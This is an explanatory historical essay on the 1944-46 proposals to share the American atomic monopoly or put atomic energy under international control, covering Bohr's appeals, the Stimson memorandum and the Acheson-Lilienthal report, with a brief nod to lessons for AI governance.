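# Proposals to share a decisive scientific advantage between nations, and why they failed

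## The American atomic lead in 1945

Between 1944 and 1946, scientists and officials drew up several plans for the United States to share its lead in atomic energy with the Soviet Union, or to put all atomic energy under an international body. The best known are the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's appeal for openness among the wartime allies, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, and the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations that June. People at the time called the aim "international control", meaning binding international rules for atomic energy or an international body to run it. None of the plans took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and an arms race followed.

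Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this period for lessons about artificial intelligence. They describe a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. In any such offer, the leader is the party that holds the advantage, and the laggard is the rival that does not yet have it. What the leader can offer depends on what its advantage consists of, which in 1945 was mostly factories and ore.

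### Fission, plants and ore

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Three months before the first test, he explained the physics in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945). Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom splits. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and frees more neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. An atom of uranium-238 may instead capture the neutron and turn into plutonium. Uranium-235 and plutonium are called fissile materials because they can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb.

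There were therefore two routes to a bomb. The first was to extract the uranium-235 from natural uranium, a process called enrichment. The isotopes behave alike chemically, so enrichment has to exploit their difference in weight. The Americans used three methods. They pumped a uranium gas through long series of porous membranes, held a uranium liquid between a hot and a cold surface, and sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. The first two methods fed partly enriched material to the third.

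The second route used a "pile", an early reactor, to make plutonium. Workers stacked graphite into a large block and loaded cylinders of natural uranium into tubes running through it. The graphite slowed the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction, and some of the neutrons turned uranium-238 into plutonium. After about three months, workers removed the cylinders and separated the plutonium chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements.

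To explode, an atomic bomb must bring together a minimum quantity of fissile material, the critical mass, at high speed. One design fired a piece of uranium-235 into another down a gun barrel, and Groves was confident enough in it that he saw no need for a full test. The other used explosives to squeeze a sphere of plutonium, and gave his scientists far more trouble. Most of the project's effort, however, went into making the fissile material. The uranium works in Tennessee employed about 32,000 construction workers and 47,000 operators in April 1945, some thirteen times the staff of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. Spending had reached $1.49 billion by the end of March, including $1.15 billion on construction. In December 1942 the project's leaders had decided to build three major plants at once because they expected at least one method to fail. All three worked, but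 none well enough for the project to safely drop the others.

The plants needed uranium ore, and Groves knew of only three moderately substantial sources: the Belgian Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau. The Congo's deposits were by far the richest and largest.

### What there was to share

A leader in 1945 had four different things to share and could give away one without giving away the rest, though many Americans thought of them as a single secret.

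Scientific knowledge was the least exclusive part of the American lead. Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), which he took to Harry Truman two weeks after Truman became president, noted that many scientists in many countries knew parts of the process, though few knew the whole. That November, Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that other nations could catch up on the basic science in perhaps two years if they tried seriously.

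Manufacturing know-how, which engineers and operators had gained by building and running the plants, was harder to obtain. At the same hearings the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, asked how long the Americans themselves would need if they had to start again. Groves had estimated two years if they had thrown away their notebooks and had to repeat the experiments. With the notebooks, he said, the job would be a lot easier but would still take almost two years. McMahon then suggested that a builder who already knew the best process could save time by using it alone. Groves replied that this would take longer, three or even four years, and would not give the details in public. A single process would probably have been slower because, according to his April memorandum, the methods worked best in combination. If Groves was right, a full set of documents would have saved an experienced builder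 only a little time, though a country that had never built such plants might have gained more from them.

The American lead also included ore, fissile material, factories and finished bombs. A government can close these, lock them up or transfer them to another owner. It can also, at least in principle, take them back if a deal collapses, which it cannot do with knowledge.

The peaceful benefits, such as electric power and materials for medicine and research, came last and were largely a hope in 1945. When asked whether the material had a peacetime use, Groves answered, "we hope it has. We think it has. We do not know yet".

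The early American proposals differed in what they would share. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two senior wartime science administrators, would have shared the science and kept the manufacturing and military details secret. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, suggested that the United States stop work on bombs and impound those it had if Britain and the Soviet Union accepted matching terms, and that the three countries exchange the peaceful benefits of later work. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson that September, supported him but added, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, that the proposal did not include telling the Soviet Union how to produce a bomb.

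The four overlap. A reactor releases energy and makes plutonium in the same reaction, so a country that receives one for peaceful purposes also receives part of what it needs to make a plutonium bomb.

### How long the lead would last

The value of the lead, and what the United States could reasonably ask in return for sharing it, depended on how soon the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. In September 1944, Bush and Conant estimated that this would take three or four years, according to the official history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy, met at the end of May 1945. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that most of those present wanted to protect the monopoly for the time being but conceded that the secrets could not be kept for long.

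Other forecasts ranged much more widely. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, has collected many of them.

| Forecaster | Date | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 to 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Stimson | September 1945 | 4 to 20 years | 1949–65 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
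| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

The first American test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945 and the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted about 49 months. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was nearly exact if counted from Trinity, but almost a year too short if counted from their memorandum.

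Groves knew more about the bomb project than anyone, yet his November forecast was the least accurate of these forecasts. In public he cited the backwardness of a war-damaged economy and his poor opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists. The physicists had met leading Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them as able as the people at Los Alamos. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer estimates, but he does not conclude that the physicists understood the problem better. Groves expected the obstacles that slowed the Soviet project most (scarce uranium, ruined heavy industry, the needs of civilians), but he left out Stalin's readiness to override them, whatever the harm to the population. He also seems to have made no allowance for spying, although he had reported in his April memorandum that Soviet agents had been seeking the project's information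 since early 1943.

Gordin adds that few forecasters specified what they were predicting. "Five years" might mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. A forecaster could also say "five years" in 1945 and again in 1948 without noticing that the predicted date had moved.

A leader who expected the monopoly to last twenty years could wait to make an offer, while one who expected four had to bargain soon or lose the chance. Stimson thought this difference mattered less than it seemed, because the Soviet Union would eventually have the bomb on either estimate. He cared more about whether it would by then be a willing partner. Patterson reached the same conclusion from the longest estimate, arguing that policy should aim to prevent a race because American control would not last more than twenty years.

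### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves also had a secret reason for his long estimate. He chaired the Combined Development Trust, a joint agency that Roosevelt and Churchill created in June 1944 with $25 million to buy up uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can also turn into fissile material. That September Belgium agreed to sell a large quantity of Congo ore and, under certain conditions, to let the two governments control the ore there for a further ten years. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project passed tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide from Congress what it spent on mineral rights and intelligence about ore.

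On 3 December 1945 Groves (1945) sent Patterson the results of a world survey. The Trust's group of countries controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. Writers often give this figure as a share of the world's known uranium, but it covers only current output. Sweden, outside the Trust's control, had 40% of the low-grade deposits that companies might soon develop. Russia and Argentina had 65% of the deposits that might come into use in ten years or more if cost were ignored. Groves wrote that complete control of the world's supply was impossible. He also thought the Soviet Union could probably not use its own poor ores "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and Stalin later did disregard them.

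The Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that oversaw the Trust, discussed the letter that month. Groves told the members that he had no evidence of any high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and that he hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. He asked them to reaffirm the aim of exclusive control over all deposits worldwide. Patterson had backed an offer to the Soviet Union in September, but he now saw no alternative to this aim until a wider arrangement existed. Secretary of State James Byrnes agreed, and took a plan for international control to Moscow the same month.

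The effort to corner the world's uranium slowed the Soviet project, significantly in Gordin's view, but it could not have held for twenty years. In a 2010 American Scientist review of Gordin's book on the atomic monopoly, the physicist Frank von Hippel points out that uranium is found almost everywhere. It had seemed rare because hardly anyone had needed to look for it.

### The size of the stockpile

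The United States had fewer atomic bombs in the early postwar years than most people assumed. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. When the American government offered in June 1946 to give up its bombs on certain conditions, it had at most nine.

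Very few people knew how many bombs the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

### The forum and the proposals

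After January 1946 the argument over atomic weapons moved to the United Nations. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action against a state, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto its decisions. The General Assembly's first resolution created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to propose how to control atomic energy and eliminate atomic weapons.

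Proposals to share the American lead were being made and refused before 1945. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the bomb project, rejected the idea of telling the world about the project. By the end, the talks had become a ritual. Szilard (1950), in *Can We Have International Control of Atomic Energy?*, wrote that American delegates repeated themselves like gramophone records whenever the subject came up. Most of the summaries below follow Zaidi and Dafoe.

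| Date | Proposal or event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt | Tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control |
| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill | Refusal; the project stays secret |
| 30 September 1944 | Bush-Conant memorandum | Free exchange of science, with international inspection |
| 11 September 1945 | Stimson's memorandum to Truman | A direct American offer to Moscow to halt bomb work and impound existing bombs |
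| November 1945 | Declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada | A UN commission to work out controls |
| November 1945 | Bush Plan | Exchange of information and inspection by stages; American bombs go to peaceful use at the end |
| December 1945 | Cohen-Pasvolsky Plan | The State Department's version, with stages that may overlap; Stalin agrees to a UN commission |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal report | An international authority owns fissile material and runs all dangerous activities |
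| 14 June 1946 | Baruch Plan | An international authority, with punishment for violators and no veto on atomic matters |
| 19 June 1946 | Gromyko Plan (Soviet) | A ban on atomic weapons and destruction of existing ones within three months; the veto stays |
| December 1946 | UNAEC vote on the Baruch Plan | Ten in favour; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| November 1948 | UN General Assembly resolution | Deep concern at the impasse in the UNAEC |
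| June 1950 | Bohr's open letter to the United Nations | A renewed appeal for openness between countries |

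## Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union before the bomb was used

Bohr learned of the Anglo-American bomb project in the autumn of 1943, when he escaped from occupied Denmark and reached England. Until then he had doubted that anyone could build an atomic bomb during the war. He joined the project's British team, went to Los Alamos, and by early 1944 was writing about how the bomb would affect relations with the Soviet Union. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the project before anyone used the weapon, and to open talks on controlling it while the three countries were still allies.

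Bohr set out the case in two memoranda, dated 3 July 1944 and 24 March 1945. He published long passages from both in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

### The argument

Bohr started from the view that the American and British lead would not last. Without an agreement on control, he wrote, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He did not predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and his argument, like Stimson's in 1945, did not depend on the date.

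Bohr also expected bombs to become easier to make. The project was huge but had needed less effort than people had anticipated, and the scientists kept finding new ways to produce fissile material and to strengthen the explosion. By March 1945 he thought that any country with large industrial resources might soon be able to make such weapons. In a 1964 talk, published in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023), Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, recalled that Bohr already knew something about the possibility of a hydrogen bomb but had perhaps expected production to get easier faster than it did.

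Bohr thought an ordinary arms treaty would not be enough, because a government could sign one and then build a plant in secret. He argued that every country would need full access to scientific discoveries, and that every major industrial and military enterprise would have to be open to international control. He thought such control could work because making fissile material takes a distinctive kind of effort, which inspectors with a right of entry could recognise. But he also expected production to get easier, and a simpler process might be easier to hide. Bohr answered that the work would remain distinctive despite any technical refinements, but he did not show why.

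Secrecy would cause a race even if no government wanted one. Fear of being left behind had already led several countries to explore atomic weapons in secret during the war. A government that cannot see into its rivals' laboratories has the same reason to start work in peacetime. Yet no government would open its military preparations to others without a guarantee of common security in return. Bohr therefore saw openness and security as parts of a single bargain that somebody had to propose.

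Bohr thought the side with the lead should make the proposal, and soon. While the bomb was unfinished, it could raise the subject "in a spirit of friendly advice". If it waited until the competition was well advanced, the same proposal would look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. Every American plan that reached the Soviet Union came after Hiroshima.

Bohr did not expect the wartime alliance to survive the peace as things stood, and he knew that openness would be very hard for the Soviet government. But according to Oppenheimer, he also hoped that a shared danger, an early approach and the offer of full cooperation in science and industry might change the whole character of Soviet policy. A reader can accept that the lead was temporary and that secrecy was dangerous, and still doubt that hope.

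### What Bohr asked for first

In his March 1945 memorandum, Bohr suggested a small first step. The governments would ask each other only what each would do if the known prospects of atomic physics were realised to an extent that called for exceptional action. Because the question was hypothetical and the physics behind it was common knowledge in outline, an American envoy could have put it to Stalin without disclosing a method, a factory or a date. Bohr also suggested that scientists who had known each other before the war could make the first, non-committal contact.

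The purpose of such a conversation was to learn something about the Soviet Union, and the United States would not have handed over any part of its lead by holding it. Bohr argued that governments could judge each other's sincerity only once they began to discuss what each would concede. A Soviet refusal to talk would therefore have been useful information too.

He left most of the rest to statesmen and technical experts. He proposed a standing expert committee, attached to an international security organisation, which would follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the controls. But he did not specify:

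- what the "compensating guarantee of common security" would consist of;
- what would happen to a country that shut inspectors out;
- whether the United States would stop making bombs while the talks went on;
- what the leader should do if Stalin agreed to talk and built a bomb anyway.

The negotiators of 1946 spent most of their time on questions of this kind.

### The meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

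Bohr approached Roosevelt and Churchill through people they trusted. In Washington he talked to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to Roosevelt, who had heard of the project without formal clearance. Frankfurter took Bohr's ideas to the president early in 1944 and reported that Roosevelt was impressed. As Aaserud (2006) recounts in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Frankfurter then encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the postwar situation with him. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's part in the project, helped arrange Bohr's journey. He supported Bohr privately but thought it was the wrong time to back him officially.

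In England, Bohr received a letter from Peter Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist and old colleague, inviting him to the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British secret service agreed that it might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and they drafted a friendly refusal together. Bohr took the letter as a sign that the Russians were interested in atomic weapons, and so as a reason to talk to them soon. It later counted against him because it meant he had been in touch with a Russian.

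Churchill met Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's vague way of speaking and "inarticulate whisper" would keep him from making his case, and they did. Churchill seems not to have let him finish his explanation, and talked about other things with Lord Cherwell, his scientific adviser. Six days later Bohr (1944) tried again in writing, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill*. He described the scale of the project, praised Anglo-American cooperation, and mentioned the prospect of competition and the problem of control. But he did not name the Soviet Union or ask Churchill to share any information, so Churchill could have read the whole letter without realizing that it contained a proposal.

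The meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August seemed to go much better. Roosevelt spoke highly of Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill, whom he was about to meet at Quebec. Bohr left greatly encouraged.

The two leaders discussed the subject in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* they refused to inform the world about the project, and agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". They also agreed to continue full collaboration between Britain and the United States after the war, and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Cherwell, Anderson and others defended Bohr, but Bohr never spoke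 to Roosevelt again.

Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had largely misunderstood the proposal. Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority. He had not asked them to tell the world, and would have left any public statement until the governments had agreed and the bomb existed.

On 22 September, three days after the Hyde Park agreement, Roosevelt questioned Vannevar Bush about Bohr, with Cherwell in the room. The president was "very much disturbed" about security and wanted to know how Frankfurter had found out. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Bush, too, misunderstood Bohr. He took Bohr to want immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Britain and America through joint control. The last is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. The next day, Bush told Conant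 in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves saw little danger of Bohr's being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the project, but by then concern about security had displaced the political question.

Bohr might have kept Roosevelt's interest if he had spoken more clearly, but Churchill had his own reasons to refuse. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* traces them to at least 1943, when he warned Bush that Germany or Russia might win the race for a weapon of "international blackmail". He wanted an Anglo-American monopoly that would secure the peace as well as win the war. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 also required each country to get the other's consent before giving a third party information about the bomb, so Roosevelt could not have told Stalin about it without persuading Churchill or breaking the agreement.

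### Bush and Conant take up the problem

Bush left the White House alarmed for a different reason. Roosevelt had talked about the postwar handling of the bomb as though he and Churchill had largely settled it, and he had not consulted his own advisers. On 25 September, according to a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush told Stimson that the president evidently hoped to hold the bomb closely with Britain and so "control the peace of the world". Bush feared that this would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. Stimson largely agreed, but doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain this. Stimson still asked for a short paper, if only to complete the record.

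The result was the Bush-Conant memorandum of 30 September. Bush and Conant reached several of Bohr's conclusions by their own reasoning: the lead was short, secrecy would not preserve it, and a race could be fatal. Under their plan, as the Department of Energy summarises it, all countries would freely exchange scientific information through an international organisation, whose inspectors would have unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military facilities everywhere. They also warned of future "super-super" bombs that guided missiles could carry, and urged the government to demonstrate the first bomb to the Japanese before using it on them, according to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 press report in Papers Past.

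Bohr wanted political talks with the Soviet government while the bomb was still unfinished, whereas Bush and Conant were designing an arrangement for the postwar world and had no plan to raise it with Stalin during the war. Bush had told Roosevelt that he favoured disclosing almost everything about the subject once the war ended or the bomb was used, and hoped the Russians would then join the scientific discussion.

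Neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent the memorandum on to Roosevelt. In a letter to Conant of 24 October, which Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Biological Warfare* (2012) reproduces, Bush considered the long-term control of biological weapons, partly because he thought it would help to clarify what to do about the bomb. He and Conant could discuss biological weapons openly, and they used the subject to try out the rules they meant to recommend for atomic energy.

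Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park document to none of his advisers, and after his death in April 1945 they had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask the British for one before the Potsdam conference, according to the editors' note beside Churchill's covering letter in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. So for months, people in Washington debated whether to approach the Soviet Union, unaware that Roosevelt had already ruled against the idea.

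### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

Bohr's memoranda went to Stimson after Roosevelt died. Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May, and on May 31 its members met Oppenheimer and three other physicists who served as their scientific panel. Among other subjects, they discussed whether to inform the Soviet Union (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, raised the possibility of inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, feared that Stalin would ask to become a partner if the Americans told him about the bomb, even in general terms.

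Byrnes wanted to push ahead with research and production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee tentatively followed him, agreeing that the United States would stay ahead while seeking better political relations. Oppenheimer went to see Bohr afterwards but could not comfort him. Oppenheimer later said that Bohr "was not for committees". Bohr wanted early action by people with the power to commit their countries, before the problem became insoluble.

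Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a related case on 11 June in the Franck Report, named after the physicist James Franck, who chaired the committee that wrote it. The Franck Report argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, and that other governments would hardly trust a proposal to ban the bomb from a country that had prepared it in secret and used it without warning. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. Like Bohr, the scientists thought that the first disclosure would affect every later negotiation, but Bohr wanted it made in a private talk before the bomb was finished.

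Five days later the scientific panel gave its view on the first use of the bomb, in a reply reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. The four physicists could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, but they recommended that the government talk to its allies about the future before using the weapon. On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed, and for about a month the official advice to Truman was close to Bohr's first step. The committee advised him to tell the Soviets that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It suggested he might add that he hoped for later discussions to make the weapon "an aid to peace".

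### Truman's remark at Potsdam

The Trinity test succeeded just as the leaders were gathering at Potsdam, outside Berlin. In Washington on 19 July, Bush and Conant presented a tentative proposal for control through the United Nations to the Interim Committee (1945). Only four members attended, including Bush and Conant, and all agreed to postpone the discussion until after Potsdam, the one meeting at which Truman could have raised the subject with Stalin in person before using the bomb.

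After seeing the Soviets at first hand, Stimson wrote to Truman that no control organisation could work if it had to rely on an autocratic state with a secret police. He now advised moving slowly and considering how the American monopoly might help change the Soviet system. Byrnes opposed telling Stalin anything, and Churchill opposed any serious discussion. According to Oppenheimer, they settled on a brief mention because it would at least spare them the worst accusations of double-dealing.

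On 24 July, at the end of a session, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter, to keep the occasion casual, and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the United States would make good use of it against Japan. Truman did not mention atomic energy, ask Stalin anything or suggest future talks. Bohr had also wanted to disclose almost nothing, but through a question that invited Stalin to answer.

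Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, but Truman did not know this. The Department of Energy calls Truman's remark to Stalin the minimum necessary to warn the Soviets that the United States would soon use the bomb.

### Stimson's memorandum and the cabinet debate

In May, as Burr shows from Stimson's diary, Stimson thought of the bomb as a "master card" in dealing with Moscow. At Potsdam he wanted to use it to loosen the Soviet police state. Within two months he had changed his mind again, and on 11 September he told Truman that the bomb could not serve as a direct lever for that purpose. He argued that demanding internal change would make control less likely because the Soviets would resent it so much, and that change would probably come faster through closer relations.

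In the memorandum he enclosed, Stimson came closer than any other senior American official to Bohr's argument about timing. He wrote that if the United States kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and make an all-out effort to build their own. He admitted that approaching them was a gamble on their good faith and might let them produce bombs a little sooner. He thought the greater risk was that a Soviet Union that had built its bomb in distrust would be much less likely to accept a lasting agreement. This comparison of risks is a stronger argument than the memorandum's best-known line, "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", which is about individuals and proves little about governments.

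Stimson also insisted that the offer be a direct American proposal to Moscow, with British backing. Under it, none of the three governments would use a bomb in war unless all three agreed. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a group of nations that included many small ones, and that loose debate at an international conference would produce nothing. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last. The American government instead took its plans to a UN commission.

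Truman put the question to his cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in Washington. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) lists more supporters than opponents. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, saw no alternative to Stimson's approach, and at least five others, including Patterson, agreed without conditions. Julius Krug also agreed but wanted a six-month cooling-off period before any decision, as did two others. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, led the opposition, and the attorney general wanted to "carry a big stick". Vinson asked whether the United States would be giving everything and receiving nothing, and recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy and then slept until Japan attacked.

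Most of the discussion was about secrecy. Stimson opened by saying that the United States had no secret to give away, since "the secret will give itself away". Vinson replied as though the proposal were to hand over the bomb, and Truman had to point out that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge only, not industrial knowledge. In the notes, nobody mentions Stimson's actual offer of a mutual halt to bomb work. The cabinet never considered it, and Truman made no decision that day.

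### The open letter of 1950

Bohr went on lobbying in private after the war. He was unhappy with the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 because it did not put openness at the centre. Oppenheimer pointed out that American staff officers thought the plan would have produced openness anyway, since no secret military installation could have survived it. By 1948, with the UN talks stuck, Bohr had concluded that openness had to come before atomic controls. He thought governments would not agree on controls while they distrusted each other so deeply, and that only openness could reduce the distrust.

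In May 1948 he therefore proposed to George Marshall, by then secretary of state, that the United States offer immediate openness to every country willing to return it. Each government would give the others access to information "of any kind desired" about conditions and developments in its country. In 1944 he had proposed openness as part of a bargain for common security, but now he wanted it to come first, without waiting for an agreement on atomic energy.

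Bohr believed that such an offer would do good even if the Soviet Union refused it. A government that turned it down would be confessing "lack of confidence in the strength of their own cause", and supporters of cooperation everywhere would gain moral strength. This claim was weaker than his wartime one, since an offer can embarrass a rival without reducing the number of bombs. This reasoning also gave Moscow grounds to see the offer as propaganda. Bohr hoped that Marshall would announce at the next UN assembly that the United States was ready to do away with secrets, but Marshall did not.

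On 9 June 1950, after the first Soviet test and the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, Bohr published the open letter. He described his wartime efforts and called for an "open world", in which every country's social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, would be common knowledge. He admitted that this would require more of countries "where new social structures are being built up in temporary seclusion" than of countries with long traditions of international contact. The phrase was a polite description of the Soviet Union. The main difficulty was that, while both governments would have given up secrets about weapons and industry, the Soviet government would also have given up much of its control over what its own citizens and foreigners knew about the country.

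Bohr insisted that openness come before disarmament. When supporters of the Stockholm appeal, a petition of the same year to abolish nuclear weapons, asked him to join, he objected strongly, arguing that any approach must start with a full exchange of information. Aaserud adds that in 1955 Bohr also decided not to sign the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a warning about nuclear war from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists.

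Bohr's idea still has admirers. At the University of Copenhagen's *Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel described how the "nuclear glasnost" of the Soviet scientist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the Cold War arms race. This openness came some forty years after Bohr's first memorandum, under a very different Soviet leadership.

### Would candour have changed Stalin's course?

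Stalin had spies inside the project, so despite the secrecy that Roosevelt and Churchill defended at Hyde Park, he knew about it and knew that his allies were hiding it from him. Bohr's critics feared a leak to the Russians, but Stalin would have learned less from the conversation Bohr proposed than he had already learned from his agents. The later evidence of this spying strengthens Bohr's case because it shows that the first step would have given up almost nothing, though nobody in Washington could have been sure of that in 1944.

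The same evidence also weakens Bohr's case. If Stalin knew about the bomb and already had his own scientists working on one, an announcement would have been courteous but would have told him nothing new. It would not have removed his reasons for wanting a bomb. Oppenheimer admired Bohr and regretted the refusal, yet he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour "that gives one any shred of hope". When Byrnes finally raised atomic energy in Moscow in December 1945, he feared that Soviet officials would press him for the method of building a bomb, but they showed far less interest in the subject than he did.

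Bohr's defenders can answer that December 1945 was too late. By then the United States had destroyed two cities, Truman had only touched on the subject at Potsdam, and an American offer looked much as Bohr had said a late one would. The Soviet reaction to that offer is poor evidence of how Stalin would have received a private question in 1944, when his country was still fighting Germany and needed its allies. But it is not evidence that he would have welcomed one either, and Bohr's full scheme would have required him to open every major Soviet factory and military installation to foreigners, which was a great deal to ask of him at any date.

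In September 1940 a British mission under the scientist Henry Tizard took some of Britain's most valuable secrets to Washington, including a key component of radar and its early atomic research. Churchill had authorised Tizard to offer information without asking for anything in return. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, credits the mission with setting British and American research on a convergent path. Yet by early 1943 Churchill was complaining that the Americans would not share their atomic work with British scientists, and the exchange resumed only after a new agreement. A gift that did not secure lasting reciprocity between two close allies was unlikely to secure it between the United States and the Soviet Union.

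A private approach in 1944 would therefore probably not have stopped the Soviet bomb, but it could have shown the Americans what Stalin was willing to discuss before they committed themselves to a position. Oppenheimer thought the larger effect might have been on the United States itself. He said that if the country had acted on Bohr's advice, it might have lost its "rather sleazy sense of omnipotence" and its delusions about what secrecy could do. The cabinet meeting of September 1945 supports his point about secrecy. Its members had a proposal to stop producing bombs before them, but they spent the meeting debating whether to keep a secret that Stalin's agents had already taken.

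## International ownership in the Acheson-Lilienthal report

On 7 January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study what controls on atomic energy would protect the United States. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. At their first meeting, a week later, they decided they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and that the UNAEC would expect the Americans to bring one. On 23 January they appointed five consultants to write it.

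The group's chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that supplied electricity. The other members were Oppenheimer; Chester Barnard, president of New Jersey Bell Telephone; Charles Thomas, a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne, a vice president of General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other four ran large enterprises, which may help explain why the group designed something closer to an operating company than to a treaty. They worked on the report almost full-time for a little over seven weeks. They toured Los Alamos and the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and revised their draft twice after discussions with Acheson's committee.

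Barnard, Oppenheimer and three colleagues (1946) set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, dated 16 March and released by Byrnes on 28 March. It soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two chairmen. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of 2021 lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, names Oppenheimer as the main author. In the report's introduction, the five recall that their views were far apart at first and that they expected to list several options without recommending any. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan.

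### Why inspection alone would fail

In early 1946 the consultants began with the obvious plan, a treaty that would let every country develop atomic energy but require it to promise not to make bombs and to admit inspectors. They studied the plan with the help of a technical committee from the Manhattan Project and unanimously rejected it.

Peaceful and military nuclear work use the same materials and plants for most of the way from ore to bomb. Under a treaty that banned weapons and relied on inspection, a country could legally own a uranium mine, a refinery and a plutonium reactor. It would break the treaty only by what it did, or meant to do, with the product, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions.

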